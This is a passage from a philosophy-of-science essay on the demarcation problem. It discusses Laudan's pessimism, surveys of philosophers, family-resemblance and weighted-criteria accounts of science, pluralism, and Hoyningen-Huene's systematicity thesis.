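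Boudry's reply defends only one of the borders, though. He compares separating science from philosophy or everyday reasoning to separating the flour from the sugar in a piece of cake, and he doubts that the result would be worth the effort. One of his examples of everyday reasoning that is continuous with science is fixing a car. He therefore agrees with Laudan that nothing deep separates the physicist from the mechanic, but he would accept a rough line drawn for convenience.

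The title of Boudry's chapter comes from Norse myth. The god Loki bet his head against some dwarfs and lost. When they came to collect, he told them they could take his head but must not touch his neck. Nobody could agree where one ended and the other began, so Loki kept both. Boudry thinks that people who reject the normative border because it is blurred are using Loki's argument, and that people who reject the territorial border are not. But the argument from a blurred edge is equally weak in both cases. Loki has a head even though nobody can say exactly where it stops, and physics can differ from car repair in the same way. Boudry treats the two borders differently because the territorial border tells us little about what to believe, and because the territories depend on each other, whereas no genuine science depends on a pseudoscience for its support.

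His remedy for Popper's criterion also suits finished knowledge better than research. A theory proposed last week has not survived any tests yet. If a theory must survive tests to be scientific, a physicist who sets out to test a new one is working on something that isn't science yet.

### How mixed the sciences are

There is good evidence for the first half of Laudan's fourth premise, that the sciences differ greatly in how well supported they are. Bárdos and Tuboly describe string theory, a leading attempt at a fundamental theory of physics, which many of its supporters trust without experimental confirmation. They also describe palaeontologists who work out the colours of dinosaurs from scraps of fossilised skin and feathers. The philosopher Derek Turner argues that such researchers are at a disadvantage compared with experimenters, whose background theories often suggest ways to produce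 new evidence. Palaeontologists' background theories too often explain how the evidence was lost, for instance how soft tissue decays.

Laudan compared the sciences by features such as how well tested they are and how fast they progress, and showed that these vary. But he could not show that he had thought of every feature, so the sciences may share one that he missed. Someone who compared whales, bats and mice only by size, diet and habitat would miss the fact that all of them feed their young on milk. Also, not everyone who thinks the sciences use a variety of methods reaches Laudan's conclusion. Fillion contrasts him with Otto Neurath, a member of the Vienna Circle who led a movement to unify the sciences even though he denied that they had a single method.

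Laudan's examples also belong to different levels. A statement about wood joints is a single claim, speculative cosmology is part of a field, and literary criticism is a whole discipline. Someone who says science is well supported may mean that scientists, as a group, treat evidence properly. Cosmologists generally know which of their ideas are speculative and look for ways to test them. On that reading, an untested idea about the early universe doesn't count against the claim.

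This defence doesn't answer the other half of the premise, that the same good features are also found outside science. The cabinetmaker who breaks a hundred joints before choosing one also treats evidence properly. Laudan may well have been wrong that the sciences have nothing important in common, but it is much harder to show that their common features are found only in science.

### What past failures can predict

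Laudan argued that because past proposals had failed, future ones would probably fail too, an inference that Bárdos and Tuboly call a pessimistic induction. He claimed both that no criterion would win the agreement of most philosophers and that none deserved to. The first claim is true, but it is weak evidence for the second, since philosophers also disagree about free will and the existence of numbers, and some of them may still be right. He needed counterexamples to support the second claim, and the certainty, verifiability and falsifiability criteria all face serious ones.

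A simple calculation shows how much depends on what one assumes beforehand. Suppose that ten proposals have failed, that each proposal has the same unknown chance of success, and that at the start every value of this chance between 0 and 1 was equally likely. After n failures, the probability that the next m proposals fail too is

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

With n = 10 and m = 1, the probability of failure is 11/12, so the next proposal will probably fail. With m = 10, the probability that all ten fail is 11/21, or about 52%. That leaves about a 48% chance that at least one succeeds, which is too high to call the search futile.

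Suppose instead that one starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that no criterion is possible. Ten failures in a row are certain if no criterion is possible, but on the same assumptions as before, their probability is only 1/11 if one is. The failures therefore raise the probability that no criterion is possible from one half to 11/12, and the chance that at least one of the next ten proposals succeeds drops to about 4%. The same record can thus justify optimism or pessimism about finding a criterion, depending on whether one already had a reason to suspect that none is possible. Laudan's fourth premise has to supply that reason, because the record of failure can't.

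The number of failed attempts to solve a problem doesn't show whether it can be solved, as two old problems in mathematics illustrate. Mathematicians had been trying to prove Fermat's last theorem for about 350 years when Andrew Wiles succeeded in the 1990s. They had been trying to square the circle for more than two thousand years when Ferdinand von Lindemann proved in 1882 that it was impossible.

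The calculation also treats proposals as independent, but many share the same assumptions. Bárdos and Tuboly list six that Ilmari Hirvonen and Janne Karisto found in most attempts to define science before pseudoscience. These include the assumptions that a criterion must be necessary and sufficient, that it must apply to every science, and that it should concern the end products of science, such as theories, rather than the process. If ten proposals fail because they share a bad assumption, their failure is little evidence against a proposal without it. Massimo Pigliucci and Martin Mahner, for example, drop the requirement that a criterion be necessary and sufficient, and describe science as a cluster of overlapping features.

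*A contextualist solution to the demarcation problem* starts from recent work on the theory of knowledge rather than from features that famous philosophers of science considered essential, such as refutability or reproducibility. A new approach may also fail, but philosophers had clearly not tried everything by 1983.

### Asking the philosophers

In *Whose Nature of Science?* (1997), Brian Alters, an education researcher at Harvard, tried to find out what philosophers of science believe about the nature of science, because teachers were presenting students with lists of statements about it as if they were settled. He took 39 such statements from the education literature and asked 20 philosophers which ones philosophers would not agree on. His main survey included the 15 that at least half of the 20 picked.

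Alters wrote to 210 of the 418 members of the Philosophy of Science Association who had a doctorate and taught philosophy at an American institution as assistant professors or above. He received 187 replies (89%), of which 176 were usable. One question was whether anyone had found a universal criterion for separating science from non-science. Among the usable replies, 141 (80.1%) answered no, 19 (10.8%) answered yes, and 16 (9.1%) were uncertain. Bárdos and Tuboly report that 89% thought there was no such criterion, apparently by adding the uncertain to those who said no.

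Of the 176 philosophers, 143 (81.3%) agreed with another statement, that scientific traditions differ but share "certain basic beliefs about the value of evidence, logic, and good arguments". Given the totals, at least 108 agreed with this and also denied that anyone had found a criterion. The two views are consistent, since respect for evidence and argument may be necessary for science without being sufficient, because mechanics and detectives have it too.

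Another overlap is harder to explain. Ninety-eight philosophers agreed that science has "a unique attribute of openness", and at least 63 of them also denied that anyone had found a criterion. If openness belonged only to science, it would be a sufficient condition for being science. These philosophers may have thought that some sciences lack openness, or taken "unique" to mean "unusual", but the survey can't show which.

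This kind of ambiguity is one of the main complaints in *The Nature of Science* (Eflin, Glennan and Reisch, 1999), a reply by three philosophers of science. Reisch is the same philosopher who wanted to judge a field by its place in the network of sciences. They point out that several of Alters's statements combine different issues, such as "Consensus among self-appointed experts is the basis of scientific knowledge." A philosopher could reject it because she doesn't think consensus matters, doesn't think scientists appoint themselves, or doubts that knowledge has a single basis. Only 39 of the 176 agreed with it, but we can't tell from that number what the rest objected to.

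Alters had also asked philosophers to divide 100% of their belief among four positions: a priorism, conventionalism, positivism and realism. He sorted the replies into 11 philosophical positions and looked for links between these and the other answers. Eflin and colleagues object that the four are not alternatives, since realism, for instance, is a view about what exists and a priorism is about how we know things. They compare the task to ranking cheesecake, apple pie, mathematics and tennis. In their view, the survey's design produced the 11 positions. They also agree with Smith and colleagues, who had replied to Alters in 1997, that he exaggerated how much philosophers disagree with each other and with the teachers' statements.

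Alters's survey was bound to find less agreement than one that used all 39 statements, because he kept only those that his panel expected philosophers to dispute. He also counted an answer as disagreement if the philosopher corrected the statement's wording, which would have lowered the measured agreement further.

These criticisms do little to weaken the question about a criterion, which Alters added separately and which asked about only one thing. Eflin and colleagues themselves report that most philosophers think it is impossible to formulate criteria that separate science from non-science. But Alters asked only whether anyone had found a criterion. In 1990 every mathematician would have said that nobody had proved Fermat's last theorem, and most would still have allowed that somebody might. Alters's figures therefore support Laudan's third premise much more than they support Laudan's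 forecast. They are also not entirely independent evidence, because many of the philosophers had probably read Laudan.

### What the label is for

Laudan ends his argument by advising readers to ask only which claims are well supported. He had applied this advice to creationism a year earlier, when he argued that its claims were testable and false. This is often a better question than whether a claim is scientific. Bárdos and Tuboly mention that social insurance partly covers homeopathy in Germany and doesn't cover it in Hungary. An insurer in either country needs to know whether the remedies work, and can find out from trials without a definition of science. For Hansson, who defines science as the most reliable knowledge available, the two questions are nearly the same.

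Boudry doubts that one can always judge a claim apart from the people who defend it. Some parapsychologists explain a failed experiment by saying that sceptical observers disturb psychic powers. This could be one researcher's poor excuse or part of the theory, since the idea is standard in the field. Someone who follows Laudan's advice has to decide what the theory is before asking how well supported it is, and may have to look at how its defenders behave to decide. This is a real difficulty for assessing claims, but it doesn't show that people also need the word "science".

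A different objection is that people use the word "science" to decide whom to trust. Steve Fuller (1985), in *The Demarcation of Science*, argued that the label allocates authority, so who deserves it remains a practical question even if philosophers have no answer. When two chemists announced cold fusion in 1989, millions of dollars went to their university within weeks, and the money stopped when other laboratories could not repeat the result. Laudan recognized such effects, writing that people typically use demarcation criteria as weapons against their rivals and that calling something unscientific has social and economic consequences.

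Laudan could reply to Fuller that authority should go to whoever has the evidence, but most people who grant authority can't examine the evidence for every claim. A judge has to decide who may testify as an expert before hearing the testimony, and a school has to decide which subjects to teach without testing every statement in the textbooks. They need at least a rough way to sort whole fields or groups of people, though they may not all need the same one. *Pluralism and the Problems of Demarcation* accepts that no single criterion will do and argues that there are several demarcation questions, each needing its own answer.

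Laudan's advice is least helpful to people who fund research. A research council can't ask whether a result is well supported, because there is no result yet when it awards the money. It can ask whether the applicant's plan is sound, but even if a cabinetmaker has an excellent plan to break a hundred joints of each kind, the council still has to decide whether she is eligible to apply.

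## Science as a family of resembling activities

A research council could decide about the cabinetmaker without defining science, by asking how closely her project resembles the research it already funds. People use many ordinary words in much the same way. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein used the word "game" as his example in *Philosophical Investigations*, published posthumously in 1953.

### Games and sciences

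Wittgenstein asked what board games, card games, ball games and athletic contests have in common. Chess and tennis have winners and losers, but a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it isn't competing with anyone. Bárdos and Tuboly quote his advice to "look and see whether there is anything common to all", rather than assume there must be because we use one word for them. Wittgenstein expected people to find only overlapping similarities, like those of build, gait and eye colour in a family, and he called these family resemblances. He also compared such a concept to a thread, which holds together because many fibres overlap, although no fibre runs its whole length.

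We teach the word "game" by describing a few games and adding that similar things are games too. Pigliucci's *The Demarcation Problem* quotes a passage in which Wittgenstein denies that this shows ignorance. He says that nobody has drawn a sharp boundary around games and that the word works without one, but that "we can draw a boundary for a special purpose".

Not everyone accepts Wittgenstein's example of games. In 1978 the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but she accepts rules that make the task harder. This definition probably excludes ring-a-ring-a-roses, which Wittgenstein counted as a game, but it covers far more games than his discussion would lead readers to expect. So surveying varied examples of games or sciences can't establish that they have nothing in common.

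Dupré proposed in 1993 that science is a family resemblance concept. On his view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, some features are characteristic of science, and every part of science has some of them, but we shouldn't expect any part to have them all. His examples include sensitivity to empirical fact, coherence with other things we know, and exposure to criticism from many sides. Eflin and colleagues describe the concept as a list of model cases followed by a phrase such as "and other closely similar activities", and report that most philosophers of science who have considered the matter treat "science" this way.

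If Dupré is right, Laudan was mistaken to demand necessary and sufficient conditions, and the variety of the sciences is no reason to give up the word "science". Whether an activity counts as science would then depend largely on which similarities matter and how many of them are enough.

### Three versions

In 1983 Hansson published a list of seven signs of pseudoscience, among them belief in authority, handpicked examples and unwillingness to test a theory. Someone using a list like this knows what to look for, but not how many signs are enough or whether some matter more than others. Philosophers who treat science as a family have tried to add some structure to such lists.

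*A family resemblance approach to the nature of science for science education* (Irzık and Nola, 2011) replaced the list of features with a few broad categories, such as activities, aims, methods and products. Each science fills the categories in its own way. The methods of medical research include randomised trials, which are of no use to astronomers. The products of astronomy include precise predictions of eclipses, while seismologists cannot predict earthquakes with comparable precision. Irzık and Nola later added social categories, including professional activities and ways of certifying results. *Reconceptualizing the Nature of Science for Science Education* (Dagher and Erduran, 2016) expanded the scheme further as a framework for organising what schools teach about science.

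The categories help a teacher compare sciences, but they don't exclude anything. Astrologers also have activities, aims, methods and products. To exclude astrology, someone would have to say which entries under each heading are good ones.

Pigliucci uses two scales instead. One measures how much empirical support a field has, and the other how coherent and developed its theory is. Particle physics and evolutionary biology are high on both, and astrology is low on both. Many social sciences have plenty of evidence but incomplete theories. String theory has sophisticated mathematics but, so far, no new evidence. Pigliucci does not place mathematics, but it would presumably fall near string theory. The mechanic would presumably fall near the social sciences, since she has good evidence about the car but no theory of her own.

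Family resemblance, unlike a list of criteria, allows for degrees. Pigliucci suggests making it exact with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1. He gives no numbers, but string theory might score 0.9 for theory and 0.1 for evidence, and astrology 0.1 for both. If being scientific requires both theory and evidence, a standard rule of fuzzy logic takes the lower value, so string theory and astrology both get 0.1. Averaging the values instead gives string theory 0.5 and astrology 0.1. Pigliucci admits that any way of measuring the two quantities would be controversial, but the rule for combining them makes just as much difference.

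The German biologist and philosopher Martin Mahner kept the list but applied it instead to whole epistemic fields, by which he means groups of people and their practices aimed at gaining knowledge of some sort. Theology is such a field even if there is no God. For his list he borrowed ten components from the philosopher Mario Bunge, including a trained research community, a growing fund of knowledge, and methods for testing theories. Bunge had required a science to meet all ten at least approximately. Mahner treats them as indicators, and thinks a full list might run to thirty or fifty. He concedes that this rules out any short definition of science.

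According to Bárdos and Tuboly, Mahner also draws a different main line, between fields that produce reliable knowledge and fields that produce only an illusion of it. Mathematics, the humanities, technology and the crafts are all on the reliable side. That seems right for the mechanic, but it leaves open whether she shares anything with physicists besides reliability.

### How much the members must share

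Suppose that an activity belongs to the family if it has at least *k* of *n* listed features. Two members then have at least 2*k* features between them, counting any shared feature twice. Since the list contains only *n* features, they must share at least

2*k* − *n*

If an activity needs five of ten listed features to count as a science, two sciences may share none of them, since one may have the first five and the other the last five. If it needs seven, any two sciences share at least four.

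For *m* members the corresponding minimum is *mk* − (*m* − 1)*n*, or zero if that is negative. Under the rule of seven of ten, any three members share at least one feature, but four may share none, because each can lack three features and between them they can lack all ten. Irzık and Nola use a smaller case with four features, A, B, C and D. If four activities have ABC, ABD, ACD and BCD, any two of them share two features, yet no feature belongs to all four. So any two sciences can strongly resemble each other even if all sciences have nothing in common.

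Bárdos and Tuboly point out that there are 176 ways to have at least seven of ten features. There are 120 ways to have exactly seven, 45 to have eight, 10 to have nine and 1 to have all ten. They add that some combinations may never occur, because certain features tend to go together.

Having at least seven of the ten features is itself a necessary and sufficient condition for being a science. The family approach therefore doesn't have to reject Laudan's demand for such a condition, as long as someone fixes the list and the number. It does give up the hope of finding one feature that all the sciences share and that explains why they deserve trust. Wittgenstein would have been unimpressed by the rule. He replied "Now you are only playing with words" to the suggestion that the members of a family do have something in common, namely that each has one or another of the listed properties.

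### An illustration with ten features

The scores below are only illustrative, and several are debatable. A 1 means the activity has the feature. The first four features concern inquiry, the next three theory, and the last three the community.

| Feature | Physics | Mathematics | History | Astrology | Mechanic's fault-finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim of finding out how things are | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
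| Checks that could show an answer wrong | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Experiments | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agreement with other fields | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| General laws or rules | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Use of mathematics | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Surprising predictions that came true | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained members who criticise each other | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Published results | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
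| Growing stock of shared knowledge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **10** | **8** | **6** | **4** | **4** |

If seven features are enough to make an activity a science, physics and mathematics qualify and history falls just short. Astrology and the mechanic's work each have four features, only one of which they share. Their equal scores are plainly wrong as a judgment of how far to trust each activity. If we count the quarrels between schools of astrology as mutual criticism, astrology scores higher than the mechanic's work.

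The next table shows each activity's score as a percentage of the maximum when some features count four times as much as the others. The cut-off is still 70%.

| Activity | Equal weights | Inquiry × 4 | Theory × 4 | Community × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mathematics | 80% | 77% | 74% | 89% |
| History | 60% | 68% | 32% | 79% |
| Astrology | 40% | 32% | 53% | 37% |
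| Mechanic's fault-finding | 40% | 73% | 21% | 21% |

Physics and mathematics count as science under all four weightings, and astrology does not count under any of them. The mechanic's work counts when inquiry has the most weight, and the historian's work counts when the community has the most weight. When theory has the most weight, astrology scores well above history.

Weights can't reverse every ranking. In this table, mathematics has all the features that history has and two more, so no positive weights could put history ahead of it. But astrology and the mechanic's work each have features that the other lacks, so their order depends on the weights.

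### Choosing the weights

Hirvonen and Karisto (2022), in *Demarcation without Dogmas*, suggested much the same procedure, in which each criterion has a weight and an activity counts as science if the criteria it meets have enough total weight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is more systematic than a bare list, but there seems to be no principled way to choose the weights.

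An early attempt had the same problem. In 1964 Fred Gruenberger published a checklist in the journal *Science* for telling scientists from crackpots. It divided one hundred points among thirteen items, including public verifiability, controlled experiments, humility and paranoia. He told readers that his scores were "personal, arbitrary, and biased" and invited them to fill in their own.

If we gave ten points each to general laws and mathematics in the illustration, and one point to everything else, astrology would score 79% and count as a science. We would reject those weights, but largely because we already know that astrology is not a science, so we would be choosing the weights to fit a judgment they were supposed to determine.

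The philosopher Damian Fernandez-Beanato would set the cut-off at the lowest score that any clear case of science gets. In the illustration, with equal weights, the cut-off is 80% if physics and mathematics are the clear cases, and history falls well short. Counting history as a clear case too lowers the cut-off to 60%, and history passes. The method can therefore help with a new field, but not with history, because someone has to decide whether history is a clear case before applying the method.

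Pigliucci, in his article for the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doubts that anyone could obtain such numbers and thinks Fernandez-Beanato wants more precision than the subject allows. He prefers to accept borderline cases. Angelo Fasce objects that a funding agency has to know how close to pseudoscience is too close. Pigliucci replies that the agency will have no trouble with evolutionary biology or homeopathy, but must use its judgment about a field such as parapsychology and risk making a mistake. This is a reasonable reply because agencies face that risk whatever definition they adopt. A committee can also set its own cut-off without assuming that it has discovered where science ends.

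### Seventy criteria

The weight given to each criterion would matter less if philosophers agreed on which criteria to list. To test whether they do, Fasce (2017), in *What do we mean when we speak of pseudoscience?*, collected 21 lists of criteria published between 1964 and 2016. He merged items that expressed the same idea in different words, split items that combined several ideas, and rephrased nearly all of them as signs of pseudoscience, which left seventy different items.

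No item appears in even half of the lists. The three most common, lack of progress, deficient methodology and conflict with other accepted knowledge, appear in nine lists each. Popper's criterion, in the form "non-falsifiable", appears in eight. Of the seventy items, 28 appear in only one list and another 16 in only two. Some items conflict, since the signs of pseudoscience include both dealing with matters outside the domain of science and dealing with matters inside it. Two lists include working in solitude, which would count against Cavendish's work with globes.

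Fasce also compared the seven oldest lists with the seven newest and the seven in between. Each group contains about forty items, and the average item is supported by about 22% of the group's authors. He concludes that there has been no progress towards agreement, and that this partly justifies Laudan's pessimism.

The figures probably exaggerate the disagreement. The lists average fewer than nine items, so each must leave out most of the seventy, and an author can leave out an item without rejecting it. Someone who thinks of pseudoscience as a family would expect different authors to pick out different features. But the figures count against the hope that a standard list was emerging, and anyone who wants to score activities still has to choose a list.

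Fasce's own solution was to drop any feature that a real science could have. He defines something as pseudoscience if its promoters present it as scientific knowledge and it has at least one of three defects: it refers to things outside the domain of science, its methods are deficient, or no evidence supports it. This definition is much shorter than a list of seventy items, but to apply it one must already know what the domain of science is. One must also already know which fields are sciences to decide whether a science could have some feature.

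He also objects that family resemblance has no normative force. Astrology is unlike physics, but so is poetry, and there is nothing wrong with poetry. An account of pseudoscience should explain what is wrong with astrology, and a low score for resemblance doesn't. The objection is fair against a list of miscellaneous features but less fair against Pigliucci, since a lack of evidence is a reason to disbelieve a claim. But his scales seem to get their normative force from measuring support rather than resemblance.

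### Which resemblances count

Any two things resemble each other in some way. Physics and astrology, for example, both have ancient roots, involve calculation, and have names of Greek origin. The physicist Satosi Watanabe expressed this point mathematically in the 1960s. If a feature is defined as the class of things that have it, five activities form 2⁵ = 32 such classes. Any two of the activities, whether physics and astrology or physics and mathematics, belong together to 2³ = 8 of these classes, so all pairs are equally alike if every possible feature counts equally.

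The family-resemblance approach requires somebody to choose which features are relevant. In 2018 the philosopher Samuel Schindler questioned whether similarities can justify placing something in a kind unless we already know from the kind which similarities matter. We know that a whale's lungs matter more than its fins because we know what a mammal is. But the family-resemblance approach was supposed to work without an account of what a science is.

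The ten features in the illustration came from looking at activities that we already call sciences, so the fact that those activities do well on the list is hardly evidence for it. Physics has all ten, as we would expect, because a list of what is typical of science usually starts from physics. A historian might have listed dating documents, comparing independent witnesses, knowing dead languages and explaining single events, and physics would have done badly on that list.

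A defender of the family approach can reply that every classification starts from accepted examples. Early naturalists grouped whales with fish because of their shape and habitat, then reclassified them after closer study. A list drawn from clear cases can likewise be useful if it decides unclear ones or changes our minds about a case that had seemed clear. But the naturalists could justify the change by pointing to how whales breathe and feed their young, whereas in the illustration we could move history in or out just by changing the weights, without learning anything about history.

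The comparison with biology suggests a better reply. Pigliucci thinks "species" is itself a family concept, in which bacterial and mammalian species share only a few features and vertebrate species share many more. The American philosopher Richard Boyd argued that the features of a species cluster because something keeps them together, such as interbreeding or a common environment. If something similar holds the features of science together, we can choose the features in this natural cluster and ignore the Greek names. Mutual criticism might do this, because people who expect expert criticism have a reason to describe their methods, keep good records and design experiments that might persuade an opponent.

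This would answer Schindler, but if mutual criticism explains why the other features go together, it is closer to a definition of science than the list is, and the resemblances only result from it. The idea would also need testing on cases like Cavendish, who kept careful records but didn't show his work on electric charge to anyone who might criticise it.

### Different criteria for different questions

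In *Pluralism and the Problems of Demarcation*, Blunt gives up looking for one list of criteria and one set of weights, because he thinks different questions need different criteria. People may ask whether a theory, method, community or research programme is scientific, or whether a person is a scientist.

Blunt thinks these questions are too weakly linked for philosophers to settle one and derive the answers to the rest, as they often try to do. Technicians may follow scientific methods without being scientists, and a fraud can belong to a scientific community. People can also apply scientific methods to an unscientific theory, as Michel Gauquelin did when he used statistics to test astrological claims. A theory's long record of success is weak evidence that the person now working on it is behaving like a scientist.

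Whether something counts as science also depends on why someone is asking. A court that hears scientific evidence usually wants established knowledge, which an agency that funds research can't require. A school has limited time and non-specialist pupils, so it has reason to prefer theories that are simple, broad and well confirmed. Blunt accepts that even a correct theory of everything would probably not count as scientific in a courtroom while it was still new, and he sees no contradiction if physicists call it science at the same time.

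This is the best available answer to the objection about weights. In the illustration, an insurer deciding whose findings to rely on has a reason to give most weight to inquiry, which favours the mechanic. A university deciding which departments belong in its research library has a reason to give more weight to the community, which favours the historian. Neither has to claim that its weights are correct for every purpose. Wittgenstein allowed for this when he said we can draw a boundary for a special purpose.

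But a purpose doesn't always settle how to weigh the criteria. Two members of a funding committee may both want to support good research and still disagree about how much a lack of experiments should count against a proposal. Blunt thinks philosophers have only begun to find a suitable criterion for each question, and he calls pluralism a way of approaching the problems, not a solution to them. He doesn't suggest that existing criteria are good enough or that each institution may simply follow its intuitions.

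David Resnik, another philosopher, also lets practical concerns affect the boundary, but he keeps four themes in every context: testability, empirical support, progress and the ability to solve problems. Blunt rejects even these as a fixed core, because a scientist can spend years on a theory that never gains support or makes progress. This objection works against support and progress, but a scientist whose theory fails has usually tried to solve a problem and found some way to test her answer. Without any shared theme, it is hard to say why the court, the funding agency and the school are all drawing boundaries around science rather than using one word for three different things.

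## Science as systematic knowledge

The German philosopher Paul Hoyningen-Huene thinks the sciences have a common theme, which is that scientific knowledge is more systematic than other knowledge, especially everyday knowledge. He uses "science" in the broad sense, so the claim has to hold for history and mathematics as well as physics. In *Systematicity* (2007), he presented this as an old idea that people had taken for granted but never worked out. Einstein, for example, called science a refinement of everyday thinking, and Hoyningen-Huene would only change "refinement" to "systematisation".

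Hoyningen-Huene claims only that a science is more systematic than other knowledge of the same subject. Counting the people in a room is systematic, but nobody calls it science. He accepts that police investigating a suspected serial criminal may know their case far more systematically than researchers know some loosely structured science. Some sciences, such as the study of black holes, have no everyday counterpart to be compared with. He answers that these fields grew out of earlier ones that did have a counterpart, and then moved beyond it.

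### Nine dimensions

"Systematic" is vague. In the abstract, Hoyningen-Huene can only contrast it with "random", "arbitrary", "unmethodical", "unplanned" and "unordered". He makes it more definite by looking at separate aspects of science, which he calls dimensions. His paper lists eight, and his book of the same title, *Systematicity* (Hoyningen-Huene, 2013), adds a ninth, critical discourse. Most of the examples below are his, and a few come from *The Nature of Science. A Dialogue* (Mantzavinos, 2016), an imagined conversation between Hoyningen-Huene and a sceptical student.

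1. **Descriptions.** A household thermometer distinguishes about five hundred temperatures, while ordinary speech has two or three dozen phrases for hot and cold.
2. **Explanations.** We explain a friend's lateness by saying that he is always late. Historians take more care to rule out other explanations.
3. **Predictions.** Astronomers derive the times of eclipses from Newton's theory.
4. **Defence of knowledge claims.** Mathematicians prove every statement that isn't an axiom or a definition.
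5. **Critical discourse.** Scientists organise their communities so that members examine each other's claims from many points of view.
6. **Epistemic connectedness.** A newspaper and a history journal may give the same account of last month's politics, but the journal article has footnotes that tie it to other knowledge.
7. **An ideal of completeness.** Chemists looked for all the elements, not just the useful ones.
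8. **Knowledge generation.** Researchers search huge numbers of cases one by one until something interesting turns up.
9. **Representation of knowledge.** The periodic table shows the order of the elements at a glance.

Even within a single dimension, "systematic" means different things in different disciplines. A mathematician describes numbers systematically by choosing axioms that don't depend on each other and leave out as little as possible. A historian describes a war systematically by leaving no unexplained gaps in the story and using the same standard of relevance throughout. The mathematician's criteria wouldn't help anyone judge the history. A field also doesn't have to be systematic in all nine dimensions. In *Introduction*, which opens a journal issue about the book, Bschir, Lohse and Chang point out that many legitimate sciences make no systematic predictions.

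### One thesis or nine

Hoyningen-Huene doesn't offer necessary and sufficient conditions. He holds that only family resemblance connects the various meanings of "systematic", and he says that his main thesis breaks up into nine. In *Systematicity*, a review of the book, Rowbottom asks why Hoyningen-Huene doesn't just list the dimensions and describe how science differs from everyday knowledge in each. Rowbottom also thinks the general thesis is nearly impossible to refute, because if someone found a new way in which science differs from everyday knowledge, Hoyningen-Huene could add a dimension for it.

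In Mantzavinos's dialogue, Hoyningen-Huene is made to admit that no principle yields exactly nine dimensions and that he found them by trial and error. He added one between the paper and the book. Critical discourse also differs in kind from most of the others. The student in the dialogue objects that the discussion has suddenly moved from the qualities of knowledge to the way people produce it.

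Still, the general thesis adds to the list the claim that the differences all run in the same direction. If a science is more systematic than everyday knowledge in every dimension that applies to it, nobody needs to decide how much each dimension counts, because weights matter only when a field is more systematic in some dimensions and less in others. A science that was less systematic than common knowledge of its subject in several dimensions would be evidence against Hoyningen-Huene, so the thesis isn't quite as safe from refutation as Rowbottom suggests.

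The nine dimensions may also belong together for a reason. Bschir and colleagues mention an example used by the philosopher Alexander Bird, the English physician James Jurin's work on smallpox in the 1720s. Doctors were arguing about inoculation, which meant deliberately infecting people to give them a usually mild case of the disease. A doctor relying on memory would recall the most dramatic deaths. Jurin collected reports from many places and counted. He concluded that smallpox killed about one in seven or eight of those who caught it naturally and about one in fifty of those inoculated. He had to be systematic to get a trustworthy answer. If that holds generally, the dimensions belong together because each helps people avoid error. But then reliability explains what is special about science, and being systematic is a means to it.

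### The gardener and the botanist

Primroses suit a full comparison because gardeners know them well and botanists have studied them since Darwin. Each plant has one of two kinds of flower. In a "pin" flower, the stigma, which receives pollen, is at the mouth of the tube, and the anthers, which release it, are halfway down. In a "thrum" flower, the positions are reversed.

| Dimension | Gardener | Botanist |
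|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | Pale yellow flowers in early spring | *Primula vulgaris*, with pin and thrum plants |
| Explanations | They thrive by the north wall because the soil stays damp | The two forms make insects carry pollen from one to the other |
| Predictions | The first flowers will open in March | A pin crossed with a thrum will give about half of each |
| Defence of claims | Memory of which plants lived and died | Pollination by hand, followed by a count of the seeds |
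| Critical discourse | Arguments with the neighbours | Referees and rival botanists |
| Connectedness | Soil, weather and slugs | Genetics, insect behaviour and evolution |
| Completeness | The plants she grows | All of the roughly 500 species of *Primula* |
| Knowledge generation | Moving a plant that is doing badly | Making all four crosses between the two forms |
| Representation | Labels and a notebook | Identification keys, maps and pressed specimens |

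The botanist is ahead in every row, as Hoyningen-Huene would expect, but this depends on how one defines the subject. If the question is where primroses do well in this particular garden, the gardener is ahead, and a botanist who has never visited knows almost nothing. Hoyningen-Huene could say that a gardener who is systematic enough about her plot has started to do science. For example, Robert Marsham, a Norfolk landowner, began recording in 1736 when the first leaves, flowers and birds appeared each spring. His descendants continued until 1958, and ecologists have used the family's records to study how plants respond to climate.

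The comparison is also unfair, as Rowbottom noticed in the book, because one column describes what a single person knows and the other what a whole community has found out over 160 years. Gardeners as a group have societies, journals, trial grounds and international registers of plant varieties. If the first column covered all gardeners, the botanists would probably still be ahead, but by much less.

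### Four things that aren't sciences

To define science, systematicity would have to be sufficient as well as necessary. Even if every science is more systematic than everyday knowledge, other things could be too. Rowbottom compares Hoyningen-Huene's book to one called *What are oranges?* whose main thesis is that oranges differ from apples by having compartments. That may well be true, but it doesn't define oranges, because lemons have compartments too.

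A telephone directory isn't science, though it is precise, strictly ordered and nearly complete, far more so than anyone's memory for phone numbers. In Mantzavinos's dialogue, the student raises a similar objection about army barracks, which are very orderly, and is told that order is not the same as being systematic about knowledge. That reply works for barracks but not for the directory, which does contain knowledge. A better reply is that compiling a directory involves no explanation or testing and generates no new knowledge, since the company that prints it assigned the numbers. Most sciences are systematic in many more dimensions than a directory is, but Hoyningen-Huene doesn't say how many are enough.

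A chess-opening database is harder to exclude from science. It sorts millions of games under five hundred standard codes, shows how often each move has won, and grows every week. Players publish analyses, and others look for mistakes in them. Computers have worked out the result of perfect play for every position with seven pieces or fewer, a degree of completeness that chemistry can't match. According to Rowbottom, Hoyningen-Huene simply declares that chess theory is "clearly" not a science. Most people would agree, but his nine dimensions don't explain why. He can't exclude chess just because people invented it, since mathematicians also study what follows from rules that people made.

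Hoyningen-Huene meant his remark about the police to show that comparisons between different subjects prove nothing, so it doesn't deal with a detective and neighbours who know about the same murder. The detective's file is far more systematic than what the neighbours know, with dated statements, forensic reports and a list of suspects with the reasons for dropping each. For cases like this, where research is hard to separate from practical work, Hoyningen-Huene relies mainly on connectedness. For example, engineers at a car company improve a particular engine, while those at a university look for principles that apply more widely. That standard would exclude the detective, but it would also exclude a historian who wants to date one siege, so he allows historians to show connectedness through footnotes instead. If a historian wrote about the murder a century later, working mostly from the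 detective's file, the footnotes would be much of the difference between the two accounts.

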